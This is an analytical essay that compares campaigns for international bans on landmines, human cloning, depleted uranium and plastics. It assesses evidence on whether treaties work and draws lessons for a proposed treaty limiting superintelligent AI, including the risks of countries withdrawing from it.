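Guerreschi has also claimed that winning over Amodei and Demis Hassabis would be enough to convince the others. But Amodei still opposes a pause, so he might not advocate for a treaty that prevents superintelligence.

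A private campaign makes sense when one person can block a treaty, and scientists have sometimes succeeded by reaching the right official. Velikhov could get American seismologists into Kazakhstan because he had access to Gorbachev. But a leader can go back on a promise, a new government can drop it, and a treaty would still need the Senate's approval. In September, Bernie Sanders made much the same appeal publicly, urging Trump to negotiate what he too called "the deal of the century". Public appeals reach voters and senators, who are not part of the coalition's private meetings.

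The coalition's name is also awkward. Although the American president already supported international control of atomic energy in 1946, the Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union would not accept inspections while the United States kept its bombs. The coalition says it has learned from that failure, but Chinese officials may remember the plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Xi's general support for global governance does not show that he would admit American inspectors to Chinese data centres.

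## Whether campaigns caused the treaties, and whether the treaties worked

Groups campaigning on AI copy the landmine campaign because they believe that it brought about a treaty and that the treaty saved lives. Both beliefs are reasonable but hard to prove.

### Why the lessons may mislead

Scholars mostly study campaigns that won. Those campaigns leave treaties and memoirs to examine, while failed ones may leave few records. Studying only winners can make any common practice look like a cause of success. Suppose 100 campaigns seek a treaty and 80 of them build a broad coalition. Ten succeed, including eight with a coalition. Someone who studied only those ten would see that 80 per cent had a coalition and would recommend building one. But 72 of the 90 failed campaigns, also 80 per cent, had one, so in this example the coalition made no difference.

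Participants also wrote much of the history. Williams and Axworthy both published accounts of the landmine ban. They know who met whom, which outsiders often don't, but they remember their own role best. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) attributes the near-total halt in mine exports since the mid-1990s to the ban movement and the stigma the treaty created. Governments have little reason to contradict such claims, because ministers would rather be credited with compassion than with giving up a weapon the army no longer wanted.

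The end of the Cold War is the most serious rival explanation for the landmine ban. NATO armies had planned to use mines against a Soviet invasion, and after 1991 one looked very unlikely. Governments also banned chemical weapons in 1993, without a campaign of the ICBL's size. Perhaps they were ready to give up several weapons in those years, and campaigners mainly influenced which ones and how soon. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions is harder to explain this way, because it came long after the Cold War and Britain defended one of its own cluster weapons until shortly before the final talks ended.

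### What process tracing can establish

Researchers can test such explanations by following a single decision step by step, a method called process tracing. They work out what evidence each explanation predicts, then look for it in memos, drafts, diaries and interviews.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguishes several tests of an explanation by how much they prove. An explanation that fails a "hoop test" can be ruled out. For example, if campaigners changed a minister's mind, their argument must have reached the minister before the decision. Passing this test proves little, because many other people's arguments will have reached the minister too. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were wrong, such as a private memo in which the minister gives the campaigners' argument as the reason for the decision. The absence of such a memo also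 proves little, because ministers seldom write them.

Britain's change of policy on landmines shows how much this method can establish. On 21 May 1997, three weeks after Labour won the general election, the new foreign secretary, Robin Cook, announced a ban on making and trading anti-personnel mines and promised to destroy Britain's stocks by 2005. Popular accounts credit Diana, Princess of Wales, who had walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola that January. The dates fit, so this explanation passes the hoop test. But the Conservative government did not adopt a ban after her visit. One of its junior ministers called her a "loose cannon" for supporting what was already Labour's position, and Labour then put the ban in its election manifesto.

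Britain therefore followed the policy in Labour's manifesto, and the timing depended on Labour's election win. British aid groups had lobbied for a ban for years and probably influenced the pledge, but to show that they caused it, a researcher would need the party's internal papers or frank interviews with the people who drafted it. Hardly anyone thinks landmines decided the election.

### The talks on human cloning

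Failed efforts provide another check, because a supposed cause of success should be rarer among them.

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and governments began to worry that somebody would clone a person. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means cloning to produce a baby. Almost no government defended the practice, and no established industry depended on it. In 2003 more than 60 science academies called for a worldwide ban. The Assembly could also decide by vote.

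The talks broke down over research on embryos. Scientists hoped to clone embryos and take stem cells from them after a few days, without placing them in a womb. The academies, Britain and Belgium wanted this research to stay legal. The United States, Costa Rica, the Holy See and dozens of other governments wanted to ban all human cloning. They believed a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would amount to tacit approval of creating human embryos in order to destroy them.

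In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to put the subject off for two years, which the Assembly later shortened to one. Neither side could get a treaty that the other would join, so they settled for a declaration. The Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asks states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". That wording let a government claim that its research was compatible with human dignity. Britain voted against the declaration and said its research would continue.

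There is still no worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning, even though nearly everyone opposed it. Supporters of a wider cloning ban feared that accepting a ban on reproductive cloning alone would end their chances of getting the rest. AI campaigners could split in a similar way. Some people who want to prohibit superintelligence also want to halt all frontier development, and they might see a treaty on superintelligence alone as permission to build everything short of it.

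### The campaign against depleted uranium

Depleted uranium is a dense metal left over from enriching uranium for reactors and bombs. Armies use it in shells that pierce tank armour. It is weakly radioactive and, like other heavy metals, toxic. American and British forces fired about 300 tonnes of it in the 1991 Gulf War.

Campaigners founded the International Coalition to Ban Uranium Weapons in 2003 and modelled it on the landmine campaign. The coalition had a single demand and more than 100 member organisations. In 2007 Belgium became the first country to pass a law against the weapons, as it had been with landmines. At the UN General Assembly in 2012, 155 states supported a resolution on depleted uranium, and only the United States, Britain, France and Israel voted against it.

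But that resolution asked for caution, more research and disclosure of where armies had fired the shells. It did not call for talks on a ban, and no government offered to host any. Doctors in Iraq had reported more cancers and birth defects, while reviews by the World Health Organization and Britain's Royal Society found that the risk to most people was low. The dispute was hard to settle because wartime health records were poor and nobody can trace a particular tumour to a shell the way a surgeon can trace a lost leg to a mine. The leading human rights organisations mostly stayed away, which fits Carpenter's account of how they choose their issues. In 2023 Britain and the United States both agreed to supply depleted uranium shells to Ukraine.

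### The plastics treaty

The plastics talks began with much of what AI campaigners want. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly asked for a legally binding agreement covering the whole life of plastic, including its production, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*. Negotiators had two years to write it. Norway, which had led the effort on cluster munitions, joined Rwanda in leading a group of governments that wanted strong rules. Environmental organisations formed large coalitions, and photographs of plastic-covered beaches made the problem easy to understand.

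Talks on plastics in Busan in late 2024 and Geneva in August 2025 both ended without a treaty. The chair then resigned, and governments met for one day in February 2026 to elect officers. About 100 countries want to address the growth in plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on it, as KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reported on 5 December. The new chair, Julio Cordano, has written a paper with optional wording that would leave production, or at least its level, outside the treaty. A lawyer at the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, said it reads like an American and Saudi "wish list". Cordano replied that everybody has to be able to accept the treaty.

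Delegates will discuss the paper next week, and formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027. Cordano told The New Indian Express that governments can adopt an ambitious treaty by consensus (*Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*). Requiring consensus would let the oil producers keep production limits out. Campaigners have also lost access as the talks have moved into private meetings, according to Eco-Business (*As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*).

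The table compares these efforts with the landmine campaign.

| | Landmines | Human cloning | Depleted uranium | Plastics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters agreed on one demand | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Large NGO coalition | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Governments leading the effort | Yes | Yes, but on opposing sides | No, apart from national laws | Yes |
| Mandate for a binding text | Yes | Only to consider one | No | Yes |
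| Talks could go ahead over objections | Yes | Yes | Talks never began | Not so far |
| Experts agreed on the harm | Yes | Yes, for reproductive cloning | No | Largely |
| Opponents had little to lose | Mostly | Not if the ban covered research | No | No |

Some of the failed campaigns had large coalitions, majority support or sympathetic governments, so these cannot be enough on their own. None of the three failures had both an agreed demand and a willingness to go ahead without the opponents. The landmine campaign had both, and its opponents were losing interest in the weapon. Three failures are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, and the plastics talks may still succeed. But those talks have so far failed despite a binding mandate and a deadline, which suggests that the same conditions would not guarantee a treaty on AI.

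### What evaluations of treaties have found

A campaign can win its treaty and still fail to change much. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the broadest attempt to measure what treaties achieve. They searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects and combined the results of 82.

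Only treaties on trade and finance had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no measurable progress overall, and some may have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the example of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the analysis linked to a rise in child labour.

Hoffman and colleagues also compared four features of treaty design. Only enforcement, such as fining a country or expelling it from the treaty's bodies, seemed likely to help. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, according to *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary by Global Strategy Lab, the research group behind the study. That is discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on oversight bodies and reports.

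The finding on enforcement is weaker than it sounds, though. Down To Earth reports that none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had any enforcement mechanism, so the study could not compare security treaties with and without penalties. Trade agreements also differ from arms treaties in that governments usually join them expecting to gain, and a trading partner can retaliate simply by raising tariffs. Adding fines to an arms treaty might not make it work like a trade agreement, and it might persuade the most important countries to stay out.

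The analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. An average can also show no effect even if some of the treaties worked very well. The Montreal Protocol, which backed its limits with trade restrictions, ended nearly all production of the chemicals it controls.

Comparing members with non-members can also mislead. If a treaty creates a stigma that makes everyone use fewer mines, including countries that never joined, the two groups will look alike, and a researcher might conclude that the treaty did nothing. The comparison can instead overstate a treaty's effect, because countries often join treaties that require only what they already meant to do, so high compliance may show that the treaty required very little.

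### What happened to landmines

The landmine treaty is a good case for testing these arguments, because campaigners have collected figures on it for almost 30 years.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or injured | About 25 a day in 1999, and nine a day in 2013 | 6,929 in 2025, or 19 a day |
| Stocks held by members | | 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines |
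| Stocks held by non-members | Estimated at 160 million in 1999 | Perhaps under 50 million |
| Countries that make mines or keep the option | More than 50 had made them at some time | 15 |

The casualty total for 2025 is the highest since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The total is a poor measure of whether treaty members keep their promises, because half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined. It also includes casualties from unexploded bombs and shells. In 2024, when researchers could compare types of device, mines improvised by armed groups caused a third of casualties and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused a quarter. But casualties from factory-made mines had more than tripled since 2020, from 439 to 1,540, so the recent rise does include casualties from the weapon that the treaty bans.

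The destruction of members' mine stocks is the clearest achievement, because governments had to act and report on it, and destroyed mines can't be laid. Of the 162 members, 157 say they have no stocks. Nearly all of the apparent fall in non-members' stocks comes from a corrected estimate for China. Researchers once estimated that China had 110 million mines, but in 2014 China told them that it had fewer than five million.

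The decline in mine production has started to reverse. The number of countries that make mines or reserve the right to do so rose from 12 to 15 in a year, partly because some of the countries leaving the treaty want mines again.

These figures come from *Landmine Monitor*, which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) set up in 1998. It has no inspectors or right of entry. Its researchers read governments' reports, seek help from local groups and search public sources. For example, they followed Indian mine production through an online database of government contracts and found Ukrainian groups on social media raising money to 3D-print mines. The ICBL calls the project the treaty's de facto monitoring system, and no government body does the same work as regularly.

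The campaign both promotes the treaty and measures its results, so readers have reason to look for independent checks. For 2024, its researchers counted 293 casualties in Ukraine, and the UN human rights office counted 283. The campaign itself warns that the counts may be close only because both miss the same people. It also reports results that reflect poorly on the treaty. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stocks, Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still have mines. Ukraine has also made and used new mines during its war with Russia, despite being a member of the treaty.

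The United States shows how restraint can weaken in a country that has not joined the treaty. In late 2024 it sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, the first transfer between governments that the campaign had confirmed since its reports began. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), the campaign's 2026 report says the United States "possibly" used mines itself, because images suggest that its aircraft scattered anti-vehicle mines in Iran in March.

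Nobody can observe how many people mines would have hurt without the treaty. The low casualties of 2013 followed the ban, but also years of mine clearance and fewer large wars. The treaty was probably responsible for much of the destruction of stockpiled mines, for which it set a four-year deadline. It probably had less effect on the swings in casualties, which have followed the wars in Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine.

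### Five countries leave

No country had left the Mine Ban Treaty before 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that summer, and the last withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026. Three countries joined at about the same time, so membership fell only slightly.

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that military threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes. Poland now plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

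Some of their armies had been less keen to leave the treaty. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving, and their commander said that more modern weapons could be more effective. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told parliament there was currently no need to withdraw. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard the mines as a critical capability. Military judgements can change, but the governments may also have wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they were serious about defence.

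Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. Its parliament had approved the withdrawal in July 2024. Officials argued that Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine and that Lithuania should not deny itself any means of defence. Lithuania had no cluster munitions when it joined or when it left.

The ICBL responded to the mine withdrawals with an alert on 18 March 2025, the day of the ministers' announcement. More than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition, 101 Nobel laureates signed a statement, and Axworthy joined an appeal. None of the five governments changed its mind. By condemning Russia's use of mines in Ukraine, all five had claimed to share the campaign's concern, much as Britain had over cluster munitions, but this time the claim did not stop them from withdrawing.

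The withdrawals support the Cold War explanation. The campaign had the same arguments as in 1997 and more supporters, but it could not persuade governments that felt threatened. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when Russia seemed less dangerous. But Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. Low threat seems to have made the ban much easier to accept without being the only reason for it.

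### What withdrawal would mean for AI

A treaty on frontier AI would have to work from its first day between countries that see each other as threats. Latvia, Estonia and Finland left the landmine ban even though their own armed forces had said they could manage without landmines. The United States and China both regard AI as essential to their power, so they would be much more tempted to leave.

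A single withdrawal would also do more damage to an AI treaty than to the landmine treaty, which has lost five members and still binds 162. If the United States or China left an agreement to limit AI training, the other would have little reason to stay. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

A country could also act faster after leaving an AI treaty. The Mine Ban Treaty requires six months' notice, and Finland will need about two more years to begin producing mines, so its neighbours have time to respond. A country that already had the chips could start a forbidden training run within days of leaving. The exit conditions in MIRI's draft are meant to prevent this.

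A government that feels in danger may ignore a treaty's limits on leaving or suspending it. The landmine treaty does not let a country leave while it is at war and has no procedure for suspension. Ukraine announced a suspension anyway in July 2025. Campaigners and many lawyers consider this illegal, but Ukraine continues to use mines, and the treaty provides no penalty.

Negotiators of an AI treaty could instead allow a limited suspension if inspectors confirmed that a rival had broken the rules. Such a clause might make it easier for governments to join, and it would let a threatened member respond without leaving the treaty or expelling the inspectors. But a government looking for an excuse could use the clause first, so the treaty would have to specify who decides whether a breach has happened. Under MIRI's draft, either leading power could block that decision.
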